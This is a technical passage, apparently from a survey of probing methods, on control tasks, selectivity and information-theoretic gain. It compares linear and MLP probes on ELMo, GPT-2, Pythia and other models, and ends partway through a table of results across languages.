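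In part-of-speech tagging, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. On the treebank's development set of 40,117 tokens, these gains amount to about 40 more correct tags in the real task and about 8,700 more in the control task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the MLP's small advantage on the real task may come from its greater capacity rather than anything in ELMo. The control result shows how much the MLP can memorize, but not how much memorization contributed to its 97.3% accuracy on the real task.

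The linear probe is much smaller, but it also memorized enough arbitrary labels to be correct on 71.2% of tokens. It did not need to learn the labels of most word types to do this, because a small number of very common words make up a large share of any text.

Hewitt and Liang trained ten probes of each kind and compared their errors on the real tags. The MLPs were better mainly at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where "rental" is tagged as an adjective in the treebank. The linear probes were better at singular proper nouns. The MLPs often tagged a name as plural because it ended in "s", as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected separately that the word was a name and that it looked plural, then combined the two. If so, some of the MLP's fine distinctions come from the probe and not from the representation,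 although a manual review of errors is weak evidence for this.

In head prediction, the MLP with one hidden layer was 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real task, but its selectivity was negative. This means that the MLP learned the control task's arbitrary rules slightly better than the real ones, which is possible because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Differences in difficulty also make it hard to compare a selectivity of 6.6 for heads with one of 26.0 for tags, since the control task for heads has three rules to assign and the one for tags has 45 labels.

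Wang and colleagues also found negative values in 2026. They trained linear probes to predict the distance between a word and its head, and the number of steps from a word to the root of the sentence. Selectivity was below zero for both properties, in both Pythia models, at all 19 points in training examined. They explain that a linear probe can easily recognize a word from the model's vectors, which is all that the control requires, while the real answers depend more on the structure of the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so even negative scores could show improvement.

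The advantage of linear probes also appears in newer models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with control labels assigned to word types. One of their tasks was to identify a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. Halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe was 97.4% accurate on English, with a selectivity of 48.2 points. An MLP was 97.7% accurate, with a selectivity of 41.4. The difference in selectivity was much smaller than in the ELMo experiment, but the MLP had 64 hidden units instead of 1,000, and the task was different.

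Their other task was to identify a word's base form, so that "walk" and "walked" share a label. Selectivity was low in most languages and practically zero in Chinese. A linear probe a quarter of the way through Qwen2.5 7B identified the base form of 98.3% of Chinese words, with a selectivity of 0.000. Li and Subramani take such low values as a sign that surface correlations account for most of the accuracy. A simpler explanation is that Chinese words rarely change their form, so the real task, like the control, has one label per word type, and a probe that can recognize the word can do both.

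### Limiting the probe

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to choose the design of a probe. They looked for settings that lowered accuracy on the control task while leaving accuracy on the real task almost unchanged, and tried several common ways of limiting a probe:

- **Fewer hidden units or a lower rank.** A smaller hidden layer forces the MLP to pass everything through fewer numbers. The equivalent for a linear probe is to build its table of weights from two thinner tables, so that the probe first compresses the vector to, say, ten numbers.
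- **Less training data.** They used 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832.
- **Weight decay.** This adds a penalty for large weights.
- **Dropout.** During training, this sets a random share of the probe's inputs or hidden units to zero.
- **Early stopping.** This ends training after a fixed number of steps.

Researchers usually regularize models to narrow the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. Hewitt and Liang found that narrowing this gap was not enough to make a probe selective. A control task gives each word the same label in every sentence, so a probe that memorizes these labels can also do well on held-out text.

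The table gives accuracy on the real task, followed by selectivity. The last column shows the settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand after looking at both scores.

| Task and probe | Default | With 40% dropout | Picked using selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 |
| Tags, MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 |
| Tags, MLP with two hidden layers | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 |
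| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 7.9 |
| Heads, MLP with one hidden layer | 92.3 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 6.2 |
| Heads, MLP with two hidden layers | 93.9 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 3.0 |

For tagging, a very small hidden layer worked best. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 reduced the one-layer MLP from more than a million weights to about 10,700. Accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points, but accuracy on the control task fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, were much larger than the task required.

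The number of weights does not fully determine how much a probe can memorize. A linear probe of rank 10 has the same number of weights as an MLP with 10 hidden units, apart from bias terms. The only other difference is that the MLP replaces negative hidden values with zero. Yet the linear probe scored 64.0% on the control task, 16.6 points below the MLP.

Training on fewer sentences also made tagging probes more selective. Hewitt and Liang infer that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the control task, which fits Zhang and Bowman's earlier results with 1% of the data. But part of the effect arises because a probe trained on 400 sentences has seen fewer of the words in the evaluation data, which lowers its best possible control accuracy however much it can memorize. For predicting heads, less training data was a poor choice because accuracy on the real task also fell considerably.

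Weight decay worked best for predicting heads. At the right strength, it lowered the one-layer MLP's control accuracy from 93.0% to 84.3% and its accuracy on the real task by 1.8 points. Hewitt and Liang found the right strength only by trying several, and no method worked over a wide range of settings.

Dropout was the most popular way of limiting probes at the time, but it did not reliably make MLPs more selective. In tagging, a 40% rate slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLPs and raised their control accuracy. Other rates between 20% and 80% gave no consistent improvement. In head prediction, a 60% rate helped the MLP with two hidden layers but not the one with a single hidden layer. Dropout helped the simpler probes, raising the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Early stopping had little effect on tagging but made the MLPs for head prediction more selective.

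Even after this search, the most selective probes were linear or bilinear, and they had needed little adjustment. But the best MLP for predicting heads was still more accurate than the best bilinear probe, which suggests that a bilinear function cannot extract everything ELMo's vectors contain about sentence structure. For properties that these simpler probes cannot fully extract, Hewitt and Liang suggest using an MLP and adjusting it for selectivity.

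Choosing a probe this way means weighing accuracy against selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang give no rule for doing so. For the bilinear probe, they chose a setting with 91.0% accuracy and a selectivity of 7.9, although dropout gave a selectivity of 16.7 with 90.4% accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues reject the whole approach and argue for always using the most accurate probe.

Selectivity alone would be a poor guide, because a probe that has learned little can score well on it. At the input to Qwen2.5 1.5B, Li and Subramani's MLP identified the inflection of only 66.6% of English words, against 91.3% for the linear probe. Its selectivity was still higher, at 24.8 points to 19.9, because it trailed the linear probe by even more on the control labels. In the middle of the same model, the MLP was also more selective (64.7 points to 58.9), with almost the same accuracy as the linear probe. Most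 of the other models showed the opposite pattern.

### Comparing layers

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. The first layer may represent parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang tested another explanation, that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to ELMo's initial word vectors. Knowing the word helps a great deal with tagging, so a probe could be more accurate on the first layer even if that layer had no better information about grammar.

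They trained the same probes on both layers and on the untrained network, which mixes ELMo's word vectors using random weights. In the table, the control accuracies for the second layer and the untrained network are calculated from the other two figures.

| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
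| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, the second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than the first on the real tags but 5.4 points more selective. It was more selective only because its accuracy on the control task was 6.0 points lower. The result is therefore evidence that words are harder to recognize from the second layer, but not direct evidence that this layer contains more information about parts of speech. Hewitt writes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* that the result fits the word-identity explanation but "merely reopens the question" of which layer is better.

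Voita and Titov found the same trend with an MLP that had two hidden layers. They used the test set, which they consider more reliable because Hewitt and Liang had used the development set to decide when to stop training. Control accuracy was 96.3% on the initial word vectors, 91.9% on the first layer and 89.4% on the second. Accuracy on the real tags was 93.7%, 97.5% and 97.3%. Selectivity for the word vectors was therefore −2.6. These vectors contain no context but identify the word almost perfectly, and the labels in the control task depend only on the word.

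The comparison with the untrained network is a stronger case for using selectivity. The MLP probe was no more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained network, but it was much less able to recognize words from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that, to reach the same accuracy, the second-layer probe must have relied on properties that ELMo acquired in training.

This argument is plausible, but saying that probes on the second layer are "unable" to rely on word identity overstates it. The MLP still gave the correct control label for 88.2% of tokens, so it could identify most of the words. The linear probe supports the argument better because its control accuracy was lower (65.2%) and it was slightly more accurate on the real tags than the probe on the untrained network.

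Selectivity added less for predicting heads, because accuracy alone already separated the trained layers from the untrained network. The bilinear probe's accuracy was 79.9% on the untrained network, 89.7% on the first layer and 84.5% on the second, and its selectivity was −4.3, 6.7 and 6.2, respectively. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective for all their probes, but the bilinear probe was half a point more selective on the first layer. The MLP was more selective on the second layer, at 1.4 against −1.0 on the first.

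Accuracy and selectivity also rank the layers of newer models differently. In Li and Subramani's results for English inflection, the linear probe's accuracy on the smaller version of BERT peaked at 97.7% halfway through the network and fell to 95.1% at the end, while selectivity rose from 55.6 to 60.9. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell from 97.7% a quarter of the way through to 96.6% halfway, while selectivity rose from 38.3 to 53.8. In both models, the control labels were harder to learn from the later layer, as in ELMo.

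Word identity does not always fade steadily with depth, however. At the input to Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe was 91.2% accurate with a selectivity of only 4.1, so it gave the correct control label for about 87% of words. This control accuracy fell to about 46% a quarter of the way through the model, then stayed between 46% and 50% at the later points that Li and Subramani report.

The control may matter much less when researchers compare the same model at different points in its training. Wang and colleagues found that control scores hardly changed as the two Pythia models trained, while scores on the real tasks rose. For many properties, including part of speech, the curves for selectivity and the real probe's score had almost the same shape and differed mainly in height. They also examined whether each property's readability increased fastest before or after a certain change in the model's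 training signal. Using raw probe scores instead of selectivity changed the answer for only one of the 12 properties in each model.

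## Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree with Hewitt and Liang that a probe's score needs a baseline, but they reject control tasks as the way to get one. Their paper, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticizes both the design of the tasks and the use of selectivity to choose probes. A later experiment on the language model GPT-2 raised a further problem. When the researchers randomized the network's weights, accuracy on the control task fell sharply, even though the probes' design had not changed.

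### Labels without ambiguity

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks remove the ambiguity that makes tagging a problem about language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label in every sentence. The labels are also random, so the result, they argue, is a "relatively trivial task that does not look like natural language".

Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that a probe could do only by memorizing labels for words, so they did not intend it to look like language. Any real grammatical pattern in the labels would have let the probe use grammatical information in the network's representations.

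The objection does have some merit, because a probe can also memorize combinations of words, such as "love" after "they". Zhang and Bowman suspected their probes of doing this on untrained networks. Memorizing combinations does not help on a control task that gives each word one label, so the control may understate how much a probe has learned from its own training data.

A control label can depend on context and still be fixed. Wang and colleagues probed the Pythia models for statistics about short sequences of words, and drew one control value for each pair or triple of successive tokens. "Love" after "they" would have a different value from "love" after "in". Most sequences are rare, so a probe needs far more text for the same one to appear twice. Wang and colleagues also kept the sequences in the training and test sets separate, so their version could not measure memorization.

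### A lookup table as the best solver

Pimentel and colleagues point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters is the best way to solve a control task. The table returns the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new.

Its accuracy is the ceiling that applies to any perfect memorizer. If $u$ is the share of test tokens whose word type did not occur in training, and $m$ is the share of tokens with the most common label, then

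$$\text{accuracy} = (1-u) + um = 1 - u(1-m).$$

Suppose that 3% of the test tokens are unseen words and that the most frequent tag covers 13% of tokens. Out of 10,000 tokens, the table labels all 9,700 seen ones correctly, along with 39 of the 300 unseen ones. Its accuracy is therefore $1 - 0.03 \times 0.87 = 0.9739$, or about 97.4%.

The control task is still useful even though such a simple solver exists. The table receives the word itself, while a probe has to recognize the word from a vector, and the task revealed a large difference between the linear probe and the MLP on ELMo.

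The table is also a useful test of selectivity. On the Penn Treebank, Zhang and Bowman's table of most frequent tags got 89.9% of real tags right. Voita and Titov's best probe got 96.3% of control labels right on the same treebank, and a table should do at least about as well. The table's selectivity would therefore be about −6 points or lower, and Hewitt and Liang would want a pure memorizer to get a negative score.

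Lookup tables can do well even on tasks that seem to require context. Wang and colleagues also probed for whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, using sentences in which nouns of the other number came between the subject and the verb. A table that used only the last word before the verb was correct 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer. Without a word-based control or baseline, a researcher could wrongly attribute much of a probe's accuracy on this task to knowledge of sentence structure.

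### Memorization as part of knowing a language

A researcher who maximizes selectivity will choose probes that are bad at memorizing. Pimentel and colleagues ask why memorization should count against a probe, since it is part of knowing a language. Speakers learn their vocabulary word by word, for example, and no general rule would tell them that "music" is a noun.

It matters whether the network or the probe memorized a word's tag. If ELMo learned during its own training that "music" is a noun, its vector for the word may reflect this, and a probe may be able to read the tag even if "music" never appeared in the probe's training data. If the probe learned the tag from the treebank, its accuracy on "music" is evidence about the treebank's labels, not about ELMo. Control tasks are meant to penalize only the probe's memorization. Another way to separate the two is to test a probe on words it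 did not see in training, as Acharya and colleagues did for spelling.

Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe cannot predict the tags from vectors that carry no information about them. If the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, they are right, and memorization by the probe is harmless.

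Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional probing* that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They give the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the plain text but is of little use to a reader without the key. Similarly, a network may do useful work by making a property easier to read, and mutual information does not measure this.

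Some of the critics soon came to accept that a probe's capacity to memorize matters, though they measured it differently. In *Pareto Probing*, also from 2020, Pimentel and colleagues write that choosing a probe purely for its performance reveals something about the sentence but nothing about the representation. One of their measures of a probe's complexity is how well it memorizes shuffled labels. They shuffle the labels among tokens instead of word types, and they score the probe on its training data, where memorizing individual tokens helps.

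### Two cases against unselective probes

Hewitt and Liang gave two examples of how unselective probes can mislead. Pimentel and colleagues argue that both examples instead show the danger of using weak probes.

Hewitt and Liang suspected, for example, that the MLP's tendency to tag "Systems" as plural in company names came from the probe itself and not from ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more complex probes make fewer errors overall, so a researcher who relies on simpler ones will misread the representation more often.

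This reply is weak because the difference in overall accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points. For singular names, the linear probe was more accurate, so even someone who prefers the most accurate probe would choose it here. But Hewitt and Liang's explanation was only a hypothesis. Neither side tested whether ELMo itself represents "Systems" as plural in these names, so the example is not strong evidence for either position.

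The other example is the comparison between ELMo's second layer and an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to explain why the MLP was no more accurate on the trained layer. Pimentel and colleagues instead take the MLP's result as a sign that researchers need an even more complex probe. In their view, the linear probe's result shows only that the information may be more accessible in ELMo.

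However, they misdescribe the baseline as ELMo's layer of word-type vectors, which contain no context. If that were correct, a perfect probe would do better on the second layer, because context helps with words like "love". The baseline was actually an untrained LSTM run on those vectors, so its output also contained information about the neighbouring words. In principle, a perfect probe could recover the sentence from either representation and would score the same on both. The second layer led the baseline by 0.3 points with a linear probe but trailed it by 0.1 with an MLP. There is little reason to expect a stronger probe to restore the lead.

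A later experiment helps show which ELMo layer is better for parts of speech. Hewitt and colleagues gave the probe ELMo's initial word vector along with the layer's vector, so that neither layer gained an advantage by making the word easier to identify. The first layer's lead shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so Hewitt and Liang were probably right that word identity accounted for part of it. But the first layer still led, so their selectivity scores, which favoured the second layer by 5.4 points with a linear probe, would have been a poor guide to which layer was better.

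### Control accuracy when GPT-2 is untrained

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested control tasks on a small version of GPT-2, with 12 layers and 117 million weights. They compared three methods of predicting parts of speech:

- **Linear probe.** This was a logistic regression on vectors from the last layer.
- **MLP probe.** This had 512 hidden units and used a weighted mixture of all 12 layers, with the weighting learned in training.
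- **Prompting.** This used no separate classifier. Li and colleagues gave GPT-2 the sentence followed by the word in question, and took the tag whose symbol the network considered most likely to come next. GPT-2's own weights stayed fixed. Training adjusted only a prefix, equivalent to 200 extra tokens, at the start of the input.

Li and colleagues treat prompting as a probe because it serves the same purpose. It is not a probe in the usual sense, since the answer comes from the network's output.

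They checked the methods in two ways. They reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values, because an ideal probe should do badly on a network that has learned nothing, and they ran a control task that gave each distinct word a random tag. The table shows accuracy in each condition, and its last row gives the scores for always choosing the most common label.

| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Trained: selectivity | Random weights: real | Random weights: control |
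|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Most common label | 12.58 | 6.58 | 6.00 | 12.58 | 6.58 |

Selectivity on the trained network ranks the linear probe first, the MLP second and prompting last. The untrained-network test ranks prompting first, the linear probe second and the MLP last. Prompting comes first there because, on the untrained network, it did little better than always choosing the most common tag. The rankings differ only in where they place prompting, since both put the linear probe ahead of the MLP.

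Li and colleagues favour the untrained-network test and conclude that prompting learns little by itself. The same pattern appeared in three of their other four tasks. For named entities, for example, prompting on the randomized network scored 15.91%, the same as always choosing the most common label, while the MLP scored 35.87%. The exception was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where none of the three methods did better on the randomized network than always choosing the most common label.

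To explain the conflict, they also ran the control task on the randomized network. The MLP's control accuracy fell from 69.58% to 45.71%, and prompting's fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. They argue that if control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have been about the same on both networks.

This result exposes a problem with control tasks, but it does not show that prompting is the more selective method. The prefix works by influencing the computations in GPT-2's layers, and a network with random weights may have no useful computations to influence. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation and say the question needs further study. On the trained network, prompting learned arbitrary labels better than either classifier did, so it may also have learned many of the real tags from its training data. The untrained-network test could not detect this ability because prompting needs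 a trained network to use it.

### Whether only the probe can learn a control task

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". This remains true of the random labels despite Li and colleagues' results.

Accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe, because the network determines how easy it is to recognize a word from its vector.

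Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers already relied on control accuracy varying with the representation. Their linear probe's control accuracy was 10.5 points higher on the untrained network than on ELMo's second layer. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would have been the same on both, and selectivity would have ranked the representations in the same order as ordinary accuracy. The finding on GPT-2 is therefore consistent with their experiments, although it contradicts a literal reading of their claim.

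*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, still uses the literal reading. It attributes any above-chance accuracy on a control task to the probe's capacity, which leaves out the network's contribution.

The network's effect on control accuracy varies in size and even in direction. Randomizing GPT-2 lowered control accuracy for all three methods, but Hewitt and Liang's untrained network gave higher control accuracy than either trained layer of ELMo. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset every weight in GPT-2. In the Pythia models, control scores hardly changed during training, although Wang and colleagues first measured them after a single step, when the weights were still almost random.

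Li and Subramani found a larger change when they probed OLMo 2 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, for the base forms of words. As training went on, accuracy tended to fall while selectivity rose, so control accuracy must have fallen even more. They suggest that the model was getting better at distinguishing linguistic features from the control. But selectivity would also rise if words became harder to recognize in a way that hurt the control task more than the real one.

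### The same difference from different accuracies

The network affects both accuracies, so a selectivity score can be hard to interpret on its own. Li and Subramani's results for linear probes on English base forms include several examples. The control accuracies and the last column in the table are calculated from their published figures.

| Model and position | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Reduction in error |
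|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, input | 84.0 | 74.0 | 10.0 | 38% |
| Goldfish English, three quarters through | 69.0 | 59.0 | 10.0 | 24% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct, input | 90.4 | 85.2 | 5.2 | 35% |
| DeBERTa V3 Large, end | 30.9 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 7% |
| GPT-2 Small, three quarters through | 61.8 | 48.4 | 13.4 | 26% |

The probe on Gemma correctly predicted the base form of nine words in ten and learned the arbitrary labels almost as well. The probe on DeBERTa got most words wrong in both tasks. Their selectivity scores differ by only 0.2 points, even though only the Gemma probe can recognize most words.

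One alternative is to compare the errors as a ratio. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, uses such a score for tasks in which the probe predicts a number:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to classification errors. This measure clearly separates Gemma from DeBERTa, but it can rank two layers in the opposite order from selectivity. From the input of GPT-2 Small to three quarters of the way through the model, selectivity rises from 10.0 to 13.4 while the reduction in error falls from 38% to 26%. The ratio is not always preferable, because it becomes very sensitive to small changes when the control error is close to zero.

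Selectivity can be positive when a probe has learned nothing from the vectors. In Li and colleagues' GPT-2 data, the most common real tag covers 12.58% of tokens and the most common control label covers 6.58%. Always choosing the most common label therefore gives a selectivity of 6.00, higher than any of the three methods achieved on the randomized network. Prompting came closest, with 5.48, although it had learned little more than which label was most common. Readers can recognize such cases only if researchers report both accuracies and the majority-class score for each task.

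## Control functions and the gain in information

Pimentel and colleagues propose keeping the real labels and removing information from the representation, whereas control tasks keep the representation and replace the labels. The score they propose is the number of bits of information about the label lost in the removal. In part-of-speech tagging, they remove everything except the word's identity, so the score measures how much information a contextual vector adds about the part of speech beyond what the word itself provides.

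### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Researchers often describe probing informally as finding out how much information a representation has about a property. Pimentel and colleagues take this literally and define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag $T$ and the representation $R$. Nobody can calculate it exactly for real text, but every probe's cross-entropy, $H_q(T\mid R)$, gives a lower bound:

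$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the KL divergence that measures the probe's error. Suppose that a linear probe gives a bound of 3.1 bits and an MLP gives 3.3 bits for the same vectors. The vectors then carry at least 3.3 bits, and the linear probe's result adds nothing to that. For a fixed representation, the probe with the lowest cross-entropy has the smallest error and the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex it is.

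The "best-performing" probe must be the one with the lowest cross-entropy on new text. A huge probe that overfits its training data will do worse on this measure than a smaller one. Accuracy can't replace cross-entropy here because probes with the same accuracy can give very different bounds, as the toy example with three equally accurate probes showed.

The argument works for one representation at a time. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, turn this bound into an equation to show what can make a probe's cross-entropy low:

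$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}.$$

A probe can reach a low cross-entropy because the representation is informative or because the probe has come close to the true probabilities. If the representation stays the same, only the probe's error can vary, and Pimentel and colleagues are right to minimize it. If a researcher compares two representations, both the information and the probe's error can vary, so the representation with the lower cross-entropy may just have been easier to learn from. This problem matters for gain, which compares two representations. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that Hewitt and Liang's distinction between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task is valid after all.

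### Reducing a vector to its word

A control function $\mathbf{c}$ can be any function of the representation. Whatever someone could work out about the tag from $\mathbf{c}(R)$, they could also work out from $R$, by applying the function themselves. The function can therefore lose information but not add any, a result known as the data-processing inequality:

$$I(T;R) \ge I(T;\mathbf{c}(R)).$$

The gain, $\mathcal{G}$, is the left side minus the right. Each side is the tag entropy $H(T)$ minus a conditional entropy, so the tag entropy cancels and leaves

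$$\mathcal{G} = H(T\mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H(T\mid R).$$

The choice of control function determines which information the researcher treats as trivial. If the function maps every vector to zeros, no information remains in its output, so the gain equals the full mutual information. The gain is zero if the function returns each vector unchanged.

Pimentel and colleagues chose something in between, which they call a type-level control function. A function $\mathrm{id}$ maps the contextual vector to its word type, and a look-up function $\mathbf{e}$ then returns a fixed vector for that type. For "love" in "they love music", $\mathrm{id}$ returns the word "love", and $\mathbf{e}$ returns the same vector as it would for "love" in "love is blind". The control function therefore removes any sign of whether the word is a noun or a verb in this sentence.

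They tried three look-up functions. The first returns the word's fastText vector, a static embedding trained on a large amount of text. The second returns a one-hot vector, which the probe converts into a shorter vector that it learns during training. The third returns a random vector, drawn once for each word type and then kept fixed.

The theory only requires $\mathrm{id}$ to exist. Researchers don't have to compute it to run the experiment, because they know which word each token is and can look up that word's vector and give it directly to the control probe.

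### Whether the word can be recovered

For $\mathrm{id}$ to exist, no vector may stand for two different words. Pimentel and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every token in every possible sentence has its own vector. They call this assumption mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, and even vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution would coincide with probability zero.

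This makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, because a network's vectors are not random draws. A network that returned zeros for every input would also map countably many sentences into an uncountable space.

A later proof covers the left-to-right design behind most current language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely have different vectors at their last token if the model's weights start from ordinary random values and go through any finite number of standard training steps. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same vector in any model or layer they tested. Their threshold for a collision was a distance of one millionth, and the closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

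The proof does not cover BERT, which uses context on both sides. The original assumption also does not hold exactly as stated for left-to-right models. In such a model, "love" has the same vector in "they love music" and "they love films", because the vector depends only on the text up to that point. This does not affect $\mathrm{id}$, since both tokens are the same word.

A function can exist and still be hard for a probe to learn. To test how well words could be recovered from BERT, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, trained a linear map from each token's contextual vector back to its input vector, then picked the closest match among the tokens of the same text. This identified 93% of tokens from the last layer. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so the task was much easier than picking the word from the whole vocabulary.

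Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) did use the whole vocabulary in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, with linear probes on models that included Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The probes identified tokens very well from the earliest layers and worst from those around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Li and Subramani found that linear probes for a word's base form also became less accurate with depth. The drop was largest in Turkish, from about 95% to 25% on average across models. An MLP did slightly better at most depths, so some of the information the linear probes missed was still present in a form they could not decode.

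### Gain as conditional mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues prove that the gain equals a conditional mutual information, which is the amount that one variable tells us about another when we already know a third. Write $C$ for the output of the control function, $\mathbf{c}(R)$. By definition,

$$I(T;R\mid C) = H(T\mid C) - H(T\mid C,R).$$

The last term is the uncertainty left for someone who knows both $C$ and $R$. But anyone who knows $R$ can compute $C$ from it, so knowing both is the same as knowing $R$ alone:

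$$H(T\mid C,R) = H(T\mid R).$$

Substituting this into the definition gives

$$I(T;R\mid C) = H(T\mid C) - H(T\mid R) = \mathcal{G}.$$

For the type-level control, the gain is therefore the average number of bits the contextual vector adds for someone who already knows the word. It cannot be negative, because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average.

Suppose half the words in a text are "love", which is equally often a noun and a verb, and the other half are "music", which is always a noun. The contextual vector identifies the word and, for "love", also favours one tag with probability 0.9, as in the earlier toy example.

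| | "love" | "music" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty given the word | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.500 bits |
| Uncertainty given the vector | 0.469 bits | 0 bits | 0.234 bits |
| Gain | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0.266 bits |

All of the gain comes from "love", because knowing the word "music" already determines its tag. The average gain here could not have exceeded 0.5 bits, which is the average uncertainty about the tag once the word is known. In general, the gain cannot exceed $H(T\mid C)$, so some published estimates can be checked against this limit.

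### Two probes and the English result

Estimating the gain takes two separately trained probes. One receives the contextual vectors and has an error of $\mathrm{KL}_1$. The control probe receives the look-up vectors and has an error of $\mathrm{KL}_2$. The estimate is the control probe's cross-entropy on held-out text minus the other probe's:

$$\hat{\mathcal{G}} = H_{q_2}(T\mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H_{q_1}(T\mid R) = \mathcal{G} + \mathrm{KL}_2 - \mathrm{KL}_1.$$

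A poor control probe makes the estimate too high, and a poor probe on the contextual vectors makes it too low. So the difference between the two cross-entropies does not bound the gain, although each one bounds a mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues show that the true gain lies between $\hat{\mathcal{G}} - \mathrm{KL}_2$ and $\hat{\mathcal{G}} + \mathrm{KL}_1$, but nobody can compute either divergence. They could only try to make both as small as possible by searching hard for a good probe in each case.

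For each cross-entropy they used the best of 50 MLPs, with the number of layers, the width and the dropout rate chosen at random. When multilingual BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors.

The English tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The table shows how much uncertainty each probe left on the test set. (Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Estimated gain of BERT | Share of tag entropy |
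|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95% | 0.23 | – | – |
| fastText | 90% | 0.39 | 0.16 | 4.4% |
| One-hot | 85% | 0.64 | 0.41 | 11.4% |
| Random | 83% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 13.4% |

With fastText as the control, the gain is 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the tag entropy. Pimentel and colleagues describe gains of this size as small. They are small as a share of the total entropy, but the word alone removes most of that entropy, leaving little for context to remove. BERT removed 41% of the 0.39 bits left by the fastText probe and halved the error rate from 10% to 5%.

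### Results in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues repeated the experiment in ten other languages, most of them less studied in language processing research. They also added a second task, predicting the grammatical relation between a word and its head. This task should depend more on context, since "love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love". The probe received the vectors of both the word and its head, so it did not have to find the head.

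All figures in the table are in bits, with the share of the label entropy in brackets.

| Language | Tags: BERT cross-entropy | Tags: fastText cross-entropy | Tags: gain over fastText | Tags: gain over one-hot | Relations: gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.44 | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.25 | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.41 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
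| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.54 | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.26 | 0.36 (8.6%) |
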